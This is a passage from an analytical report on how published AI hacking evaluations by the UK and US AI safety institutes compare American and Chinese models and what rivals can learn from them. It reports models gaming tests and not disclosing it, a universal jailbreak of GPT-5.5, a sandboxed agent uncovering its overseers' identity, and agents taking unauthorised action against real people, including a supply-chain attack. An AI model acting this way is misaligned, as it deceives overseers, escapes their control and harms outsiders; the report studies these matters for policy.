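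Token limits, by contrast, lead the tests to understate what models can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its first two ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI said the Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". A state willing to spend more than a few hundred dollars per attack could presumably do better.

Cheating, which AISI defines as acting outside the scope of the task, can also inflate a score. For example, a model might exploit the test environment instead of solving the problem. Every model AISI monitored for cheating tried it, and the models did not reliably disclose it when asked. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Cheating makes individual scores less trustworthy, but AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often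 it cheated, so cheating probably does not explain why scores have risen so much.

A careful analyst could rely on the trend's direction and approximate speed, and on large differences between models. The success rates in the tests would be a poor guide to the chances of success in a real operation.

### Warning defenders

AISI says it tracks hacking ability to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the NCSC, which publish advice for businesses. It ended its April report on Mythos Preview with some of that advice, recommending that organisations install security updates regularly, control access, configure their systems securely and keep full logs. It also directed them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protection against common attacks. In May it urged organisations to invest in basic security immediately.

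The NCSC published a post on the day of the Zero Energy results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so it is well placed to judge what a foreign service could learn from the results. The fact that it helped to publicise them is some evidence that publication was a considered choice.

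Defenders can also use AISI's tests to anticipate what less restricted models will soon do. Open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind, so a report on a restricted American model is a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download later in the year.

It is less clear whether defenders used the time, though software makers did fix far more flaws. By September they had been issuing patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI hacking, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month, according to Martin's *UK faces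 ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

Software makers would probably have fixed about as many flaws if AISI had published nothing. They fixed more largely because AI had helped people find more, and programmes such as Project Glasswing gave them the models to do it. AISI itself is the clearest example of a defender acting on its findings. After seeing how much the models had improved, it used them to look for configuration errors in its own research platform, as it described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

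The organisations that most needed AISI's April advice to get the basics right seem to have done less. In November the NCSC complained that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Later that month it reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI tools. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Seven months after AISI's advice, many organisations had not followed it. Some may have ignored it, but others may have lacked the money or staff to act on it. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, has also argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and a warning does not change that.

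The benefit was modest, but rivals also gained fairly little from the scores alone. OpenAI had already warned about Astra in August, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, about two weeks before AISI's report. China's leadership did not need AISI to alert it either, because the Communist Party's top intelligence official had publicly voiced concern about AI hacking by September. A rival could also build its own range. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents an open set of realistic ranges from Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which describes itself as "Eastern-rooted". With such ranges, a foreign laboratory can test any model it can access, though not with the developer's filters off.

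AISI added independent confirmation, which matters because critics had dismissed some company announcements as marketing. It also reported the cost of an attack; the median run cost $168. The NCSC's advice to patch faster and expose less doesn't depend on that number, but the figure may persuade a company's board to spend money when a general warning would not. A foreign intelligence service with a comparable model can measure its own costs anyway.

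The report on GPT-5.5 is harder to defend in the same way. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from confirming that the final version worked. GPT-5.5 was already on public sale. Any foreign intelligence service could read that a skilled team had quickly unlocked a model with roughly the abilities of Mythos Preview, and that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the fix. This was more useful to a rival than another capability score, because it suggested a way to obtain the capability. The disclosure also put pressure on OpenAI to fix the problem, but telling only OpenAI at first and publishing after a successful retest would have preserved much of that pressure at less risk.

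### What AISI keeps private

AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, which protects the tests as well as the public, because a developer could train a model on published solutions. Much of the software around the tasks is open. AISI released Inspect, its testing framework, in 2024, and in June 2026 it opened parts of the engineering behind its evaluations, according to its list of posts. A foreign laboratory can therefore copy how AISI runs tests, but it cannot run AISI's hardest tasks on its own models and compare the scores directly.

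AISI has also tested many more models than it has reported on in detail. Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations when AISI had tested 22 unnamed models. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 systems. Leaving out the names lets AISI describe the general state of the technology without telling a rival state which company is ahead.

AISI publishes some results after a delay. It estimated internally in February that the length of task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and published the estimate in May. At that rate, task length grows by more than half in three months, so the figure was already out of date for both foreign analysts and defenders when they read it. AISI waited longer to publish its measurements of open-weight models from 2025, which appeared in July 2026.

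In December AISI wrote that the abilities of the two Astra models "likely exceed what we have shared". It probably meant that the models could do more than its test had measured, because the reason it gave was the new behaviour it had observed, although a suspicious reader could take the remark as a hint about secret results. AISI has argued since its early reports that state-backed evaluators are especially well placed to assess risks to national security. It probably does not publish all of its work on those risks, but how much it withholds is not publicly known.

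AISI's test environment is a more valuable target for a foreign intelligence service than its reports. It contains the tasks and gives its users access to unreleased models with the filters off. Keeping information inside such an environment has proved difficult. In a test AISI described in April, an AI agent in a sandbox identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

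A more serious failure followed during a routine comparison of an old range with a new one, across seven models and 122 runs. AISI had disabled the developers' filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have. Virtual machines separated the agents only from the rest of AISI's infrastructure, and some agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers it trusts.

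AISI disclosed the incident and, on 1 October 2026, published an update on how it had changed the security of its frontier evaluations and what work remained. Rival states could learn from this that a government tester with access to the strongest American models had lost control of some of them and had not finished its repairs. But AISI would have found it hard to justify staying silent, because the agents' actions had affected outsiders and other testers run similar experiments. Silence would also have been risky, because AISI relies on companies being willing to share unreleased models and could lose that access if they learned of such a failure from someone else.

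## Official assessments of Chinese models that also score American ones

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has published assessments of Chinese models since September 2025. It runs American models on the same tasks to measure how far a Chinese model trails. A reader in Beijing therefore also gets the American models' scores, including some from tests with the developers' filters turned off.

### The reports and the claim of a lead

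CAISI began with three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1), which it compared with leading American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to a list of updates from its parent agency, NIST. It then published three more reports within about two months, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 six days later (jointly with AISI), and GLM-5.3 in September.

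All of these models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without the developers' cooperation. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Chinese testers cannot download the leading American models, so the American scores in each comparison are more valuable to them than the Chinese ones.

CAISI said its GLM-5.2 report aimed to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and to compare it with past leading models from China and the United States. CAISI's reports also cover commercial and political matters. The GLM-5.2 report includes the revenue ($105 million in 2025) and market value ($65 billion in July 2026) of the model's developer, Z.ai. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how often the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points, and noted that the model had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1.

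Officials put the American lead among their headline findings. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time but wrote that it "still lags behind leading U.S. models". It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In the joint report, the two institutes placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest leading models on both of their main tests.

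The scores support these claims, except that only the closed American models had a clear lead. On Cybench, the public set of capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI measured 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 40.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued flaws, GPT-5 scored 65.6% and Kimi K2 Thinking 50.5%. gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, beat Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench but trailed it on CVE-Bench, with 42.2%.

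As a Commerce Department agency, CAISI has an obvious interest in finding an American lead. AISI's testing provides a partial check on CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. Using its own short cyber tasks, AISI matched the model with Claude Opus 4.6, as CAISI had.

### The scores in the GLM-5.2 report

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. An appendix names three American models and gives their exact results with filters off.

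| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Publishers score ExploitBench differently. CAISI reports the share of all available milestones that a model reached, so a model gets credit for triggering a flaw even if it never takes control of the program. OpenAI pools five attempts per flaw, so the 100% in Astra's system card can't be compared with CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

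A foreign analyst already had Anthropic's ExploitBench results for Mythos Preview and could buy access to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. CAISI added scores for those two models with their filters off, and it measured all four models under the same conditions.

CAISI also reported that each model had 300 messages per ExploitBench task and ran in a standard agent program, which CAISI had tuned to match the benchmark's public version. Both cyber benchmarks are public, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the procedure on an unreleased model and see privately how it compared with the American models. For a rival, this is probably the most useful part of the report.

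CAISI separately tested some American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. It gave them ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many of the 300 messages each completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused during these tasks, but it turned down most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, so its refusals depended heavily on the wording. These results help defenders, who need to know which models will assist an attacker, but they also help attackers choose a model.

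### Averages in the Kimi K3 report

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. They called it preliminary, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model at the time. This time they did not name the American models in the main comparisons, and the text gives averages for "the most cyber-capable" ones.

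| Result | Leading American models, average | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Steps reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The charts follow the same approach. The exact ExploitBench percentages come from one reproduced in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, where the American figure is again an average.

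The ExploitBench percentage can mislead. As the second row shows, Kimi K3 earned nearly a third of the marks without completing a full exploit. An analyst who looked only at the percentages would conclude that the American models were a little more than twice as good, and would miss that only those models completed any full exploits. On the simulated company network, however, Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed points out that the later of the 32 steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The gap between step 17 and step 28.5 is therefore greater than it looks.

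At least one model in a group must score as high as the group's average, so a reader could tell that some American model had reached 76.2% or more. The best named model in the GLM-5.2 report had scored 57.2%. A change in the test might account for part of the difference, but GLM-5.2's own score rose by only three points between the two reports. More likely, the average included newer models than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and there were few other candidates.

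The average doesn't show the best score or which company's model achieved it. Two models could average 76.2% by each scoring 76.2%, or by scoring 57.2% and 95.2%. A defence planner would care a great deal about the difference, since an attacker will use the best model available.

The institutes gave no reason for the change. The report came out weeks after the June 2026 order against public reports, but nothing in its text connects the averages to that order. The institutes may just have wanted a shorter document.

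Anonymity did not become a general rule. UK AISI named its American comparison models in its July study of open-weight models and again in December. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) names the American model in the title. One report with unnamed models is too little evidence that CAISI has a lasting policy of withholding names.

The December title reveals more than a score would. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once AISI had called the two comparable on three of its cyber ranges, a foreign laboratory could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on other networks of its choosing and roughly estimate how Mythos 5 would perform there. The estimate would be imperfect, because two models that tie on three ranges may differ elsewhere, but the laboratory could make it without access to Mythos 5.

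An institute can also describe a Chinese model's progress without scoring an American one. Japan's AI safety institute assessed GLM-5.3 in October, and its headline result was that the model's ability to write exploits had more than doubled since its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Defenders can take that comparison as a warning, and it reveals nothing about American models, but it can't show who is ahead.

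### The capability scale

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one number per model. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates how able the students are from how hard the questions are. CAISI gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.

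Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap in ability. CAISI scales the ability scores so that a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds, as in chess Elo ratings. A gap of D points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

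Suppose the stronger model solves a task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points weaker has odds lower by a factor of 10^(200/400), or about 3.16. Its odds are 0.316, and its chance of success is 0.316/1.316, or 24%. The same gap matters much less on some tasks than on others:

| Gap | Stronger model solves 90% | Stronger model solves 50% | Stronger model solves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
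| 100 points | weaker solves 84% | 36% | 6% |
| 200 points | 74% | 24% | 3% |
| 400 points | 47% | 9% | 1% |

These figures are for single attempts. An attacker who can try again without being noticed loses less from using the weaker model. If attempts were independent, a model with a 24% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 75% of the time.

The scale allows CAISI to compare models that took different tests and to estimate missing scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro's capture-the-flag score in the GLM-5.2 report is partly such an estimate. But the method assumes that hacking is a single ability, and CAISI's own results fit that assumption poorly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are within three points of each other on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 is 22 points ahead on CTF-Archive, and a single number per model cannot show this difference. Kimi K3's position on the scale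 is even less certain, because UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than the other models.

CAISI plots these abilities against release dates and draws a trend line for each country through its record-setting models. Both lines rise, with the Chinese one below. The vertical distance between them is the gap in ability, and the horizontal distance is the lag in time, which officials and journalists usually quote.

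### How many months behind

Testers usually estimate how far a new Chinese model lags by finding an older American model that performs about as well. AISI and the research group Epoch AI measure the lag of open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, but Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models in all of these comparisons.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model it matches | Lag |
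|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | best closed models | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | about 4 months |

AISI had measured a longer lag, of 6 to 10 months, in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In its July study, it gave more weight to the result on short tasks than to the result from the ranges, because there were 70 tasks and only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

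The disagreement between Epoch AI and AISI may come mostly from the starting date each uses, although Epoch AI's larger figure looks like a sign that the gap had widened again by October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the same finding as comparing the best open-weight model "today", in late October, with closed models from 6 to 7 months before. Counting back from then gives March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came out on 14 August, about four months after Mythos Preview. AISI counts from release to release, which gives a smaller number than counting back from the present, because a lag measured from the present grows every day until the next open-weight model appears.

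Other evidence fits the shorter figure. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, also reported getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a commercial reason to publish that contrast, but CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier.

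It is unclear whether Chinese developers are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a general lag of about six months, compared with about four in hacking. Epoch AI found the opposite, a larger lag in hacking than in general ability, with open-weight models trailing by an average of four months on its general index since January. The two organisations used different benchmarks and looked at different models, so a difference of two months in either direction is weak evidence.

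The Decoder suggested one reason why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would have included little advanced hacking. If this is right, the filters had slowed a rival developer as well as ordinary attackers. The scores fit the accusation but are weak evidence for it, since a company that had concentrated on ordinary programming could have produced the same pattern. Moonshot had largely overcome this weakness by the autumn, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

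### Do the tests understate the Chinese models?

AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. In CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5% to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used the prompt for its published mathematics results and followed Z.ai's recommended settings, but a standard agent program is unlikely to suit every model equally well. A Chinese laboratory would also know its own model better than a foreign tester would after a few weeks, and it could train the model further for hacking.

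AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker could make about two attempts with GLM-5.2 for the price of one with Opus 4.6. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Tests that allow every model the same number of tokens don't account for this difference in price.

Some errors instead make a model look stronger than it is. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on. CAISI's two main cyber benchmarks are public, so they may overstate the ability of a model whose training data included the solutions. Release dates also don't show when a company first had a model. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos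 Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and Z.ai presumably had GLM-5.3 for some time before August. Outsiders can compare only the models that companies release, so neither government can use these charts to assess the other side's unreleased work.

The lag was probably around four to five months in the second half of 2026, measured from release to release, and perhaps a little less for a team that tuned an open-weight model well. A difference of a few weeks is too small to plan around. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump in ability. They did so within months, but that was not a safe assumption when AISI published the estimate.

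### What a government could do with the number

The lag matters to Britain and the United States mainly as time for defenders to prepare, which is how AISI describes it. A four-month lag gives a software company about four months to find and fix the flaws that the newest restricted model can exploit. Officials could use the same figure to decide how long to keep such a model from general sale, because the restriction protects less once an equivalent is free to download.

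American officials could also use the estimated lag to argue for or against export controls on advanced chips. A persistent lag might mean that the controls work, while one that has shrunk since 2025 might mean that they don't, or that Chinese developers have found ways around them. Test scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A Chinese planner could use the lag of 4 to 7 months to estimate a rough difference in ability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best American models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best Chinese models can. That might persuade Beijing to spend more on catching up, or to harden its own networks first. The estimate is crude, because task length seems to have grown faster since February, but it is good enough for setting a budget.

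Chinese officials can also compare the estimate with what they know about unreleased Chinese models. If a Chinese laboratory has a private model much stronger than the released ones, they will know that American officials are overestimating their lead. China can therefore learn from CAISI's reports what American officials believe about the gap, which it could not have learned by testing models.

Defenders would still get most of the benefit if the reports gave less detail. They can take their warning from CAISI's summary that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6, and the only American model it mentions is already on general sale. Exact scores for newer models with their filters off add little to that warning, but they let outsiders check the official claim of an American lead. After the Kimi K3 report, readers had to take more of that claim on trust.

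## Public benchmarks, private testers and Chinese use of the results

CAISI and AISI can leave names and scores out of their own reports, but they cannot control what private testers and universities publish. Anyone can run a public benchmark, and in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai put its new model's scores next to those of the best American models. Chinese security firms and researchers have also used American and British results, but there is much less evidence that the Chinese government has done so.

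### Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Irregular, a private security firm, published an assessment of GPT-6 Astra done with OpenAI. Its main suite, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack and recover from failures. The Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks in three areas.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
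|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but its predictions were rough. Sol did about equally well at the three lower levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular doesn't give the number of Elite challenges, so readers can't tell how much weight to give the score of zero at that level.

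Irregular's conclusion that Astra could not beat "fully hardened targets" also needs care, because Irregular doesn't define the term. OpenAI staff, however, got Astra to break into the official release of a widely used browser after about 41 hours of work. Irregular may have found a real limit, or it may have spent less effort on each target. A foreign defender who took the finding as a guarantee of safety would be overconfident.

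The evasion score might be more useful to that defender. Astra was far better than Sol at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection, which suggests that monitoring a network still works against it. But the score comes from only some of the 22 Atomic tasks.

Irregular withheld the technical details of the zero-days Astra found because the flaws may still be present in deployed systems. It did disclose that one affects a widely deployed open-source database, including what was then the latest release, and lets an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Only a handful of databases fit that description, so a foreign intelligence service with a capable model of its own would know roughly where to look.

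FrontierCyber is private, so outsiders can't rerun it to check the results, and Irregular depended on OpenAI for access to the model.

### CyberGym

CyberGym, by contrast, is open to any developer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it from 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *CyberGym*, 2026). The flaws come from Google's fuzzing service, which feeds programs unusual inputs until something breaks. The Berkeley team also runs a leaderboard.

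The test has four levels of difficulty, and most developers report results for Level 1. At that level the model only has to reproduce a flaw from a description, not discover a new one or turn it into an attack.

Both of those are much harder. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), when the CyberGym researchers used AI agents to look for new flaws, the agents produced 759 raw crashes, from which people confirmed only nine zero-days.

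Scores on CyberGym have risen so far that it no longer separates the best models. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security firm depthfirst, the best single model scored 17.9% when the test launched in June 2025. Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Some of the remaining failures are caused by faults in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the fix, so depthfirst considers even a gap between 90% and 95% hard to interpret. The Berkeley group has published a successor, CyberGym-E2E, in which a model must find a flaw, prove it and write a patch.

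### Z.ai's comparison

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". The model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with Chinese and American models on CyberGym and two exploit-building tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The ExploitGym figures are the number of flaws each model exploited.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
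|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

KrASIA attributes the figures to Mythos 5, the unfiltered version, but the card lists them in a column for Fable 5 "with fallback", meaning that a weaker model answers some requests. KrASIA is probably right, because a weaker model is unlikely to have produced the 78.0% on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 40.0%.

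GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 percentage points on CyberGym, about 11 tasks out of 1,507, is too small to show that it is the better model. Each score has a standard error of about √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,507), or 0.9 points, so the difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 points if the two models' results were independent. The comparison is more precise than that because both models attempted the same tasks, but the lead would be statistically convincing only if there were fewer than about 30 tasks that one model solved and the other did not. Z.ai also ran GLM-5.3 only once, with no time limit.

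The American models were well ahead on exploits, and Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them. Its gain over GLM-5.2 was still large for a model built on the same base, and all of it came from further training.

Z.ai seems to have taken the scores for American models from other people's publications. Its notes on CyberGym and ExploitBench describe running only GLM-5.3, and for ExploitGym it ran two other Chinese models but no American ones. Its ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3 (32.2%) and GLM-5.2 (24.4%) are identical to those in an assessment published three weeks earlier by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes. Z.ai and the institutes could have used a common source, but Z.ai more likely copied the figures from the assessment into its own advertising.

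The institutes had given only an average for the leading American models, 76.2%. Z.ai's table lists models by name, with scores of 78.0% and 76.5%. Leaving out the names therefore hid little from anyone who also read the companies' own results.

Z.ai followed American practice in its release as well. It held back the weights for about two weeks of security checks and limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. According to Axios, it also opened a site listing more than 2,400 flaws its models had found, and offered to scan open-source projects. These steps resemble Anthropic's April launch of Mythos Preview, except that Z.ai's main restriction was temporary. Z.ai admitted it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. The download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

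American companies also read the Chinese scores. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and warned that open-weight models with such skills would worsen the threat from hackers.

### Who in China has used the results

The most detailed example comes from the Chinese security firm NSFOCUS. Its *Security Plan for "AI Threats"* (May 2026) repeats AISI's results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and the expert tasks, including the average number of steps completed. It also gives Anthropic's figures from CyberGym, Firefox and the large open-source test, which it labels as public disclosures.

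NSFOCUS reported the 181 Firefox exploits as evidence of a broad improvement but left out Anthropic's explanation that almost all of them used the same two flaws. It was more careful about real operations, writing that a state's hackers need to stay hidden for long periods, that current models had not shown they could do this, and that AI attackers were likely to set off alarms in a well-defended network.

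NSFOCUS then advised "relevant departments", a common Chinese term for government bodies, to encourage domestic developers to build better agent software around their models. British and American scores therefore appeared in policy advice to the Chinese government within about two months of publication. NSFOCUS sells security products, so it had a commercial reason to give that advice. No public evidence shows whether officials followed it.

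Academic advisers cited an example of AI hacking rather than a test score. *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in a series from the country's national science think tank. It described Mythos Preview's exploit for the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw as a milestone in autonomous hacking, and recommended that China build security models and agent protocols under its own control. It cited CAISI's work on standards for AI agents but no test results from CAISI or AISI.

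American comparisons also reach Chinese readers in translation. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) carried a Chinese version of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report says DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle simple tasks in Cybench but needed human guidance for complex exploits, while GPT-5 could do some of a mid-level operator's work without help. The Chinese editors told readers to treat the text critically, as a guide to how Americans think about Chinese AI. This use differs from measuring a model, and keeping scores secret would not be enough to prevent it.

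Officials have been less specific. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese officials privately feared the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly raised a similar concern in the journal of China's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported that he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English.

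The minister wrote that some countries could now find many flaws quickly, link them into attacks and complete complex hacking tasks, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that the minister cited the models' capabilities but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The minister's description matches what Anthropic and AISI had published, but he could equally have relied on news coverage or secret intelligence.

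There is little public evidence that the Chinese government uses the scores. No Chinese official or military writer is known to have quoted a cyber score from CAISI or AISI. The Ministry of State Security has very probably read the published documents, since a commercial firm could summarise them within weeks, but that is an inference. Intelligence services don't disclose what they read, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that they ignore the scores.

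### Do scores give a rival a target?

One argument against publishing is that a high score shows a rival what to aim for and gives it a reason to race. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, comes closest to bearing this out. At a conference in Beijing on 24 June he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that "cannot be held solely in the hands of others". A Chinese equivalent, he argued, would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", as Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?*

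On the same day 360 presented what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Zhou claimed it had found 3,432 flaws and that the government had confirmed 105 of them. He put the gap with American models at 20% to 30%, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*. These figures come from a company that, like NSFOCUS, profits when the threat seems large.

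But Zhou's complaint was mainly about access. Project Glasswing had left China out, so Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws with a model that Chinese defenders had no access to. He could have made the same speech if Anthropic had announced the programme without any benchmark results. To avoid provoking him, Anthropic would have had to hide the model's existence, which had already leaked in March.

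Z.ai's record doesn't suggest that the American announcement started the company's effort either. Its CyberGym score rose from 23.5% for GLM-4.7 to 43.2% for GLM-5, according to BestHub's *How GLM-5 Advances AI with Bigger Scale, Sparse Attention, and Agent Capabilities*. GLM-5 came out in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Individual researchers have other reasons to compete. In a September blog post, Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would build the same models anyway. He also didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Neither reason depends on test scores, though one blog post can't represent a whole industry.

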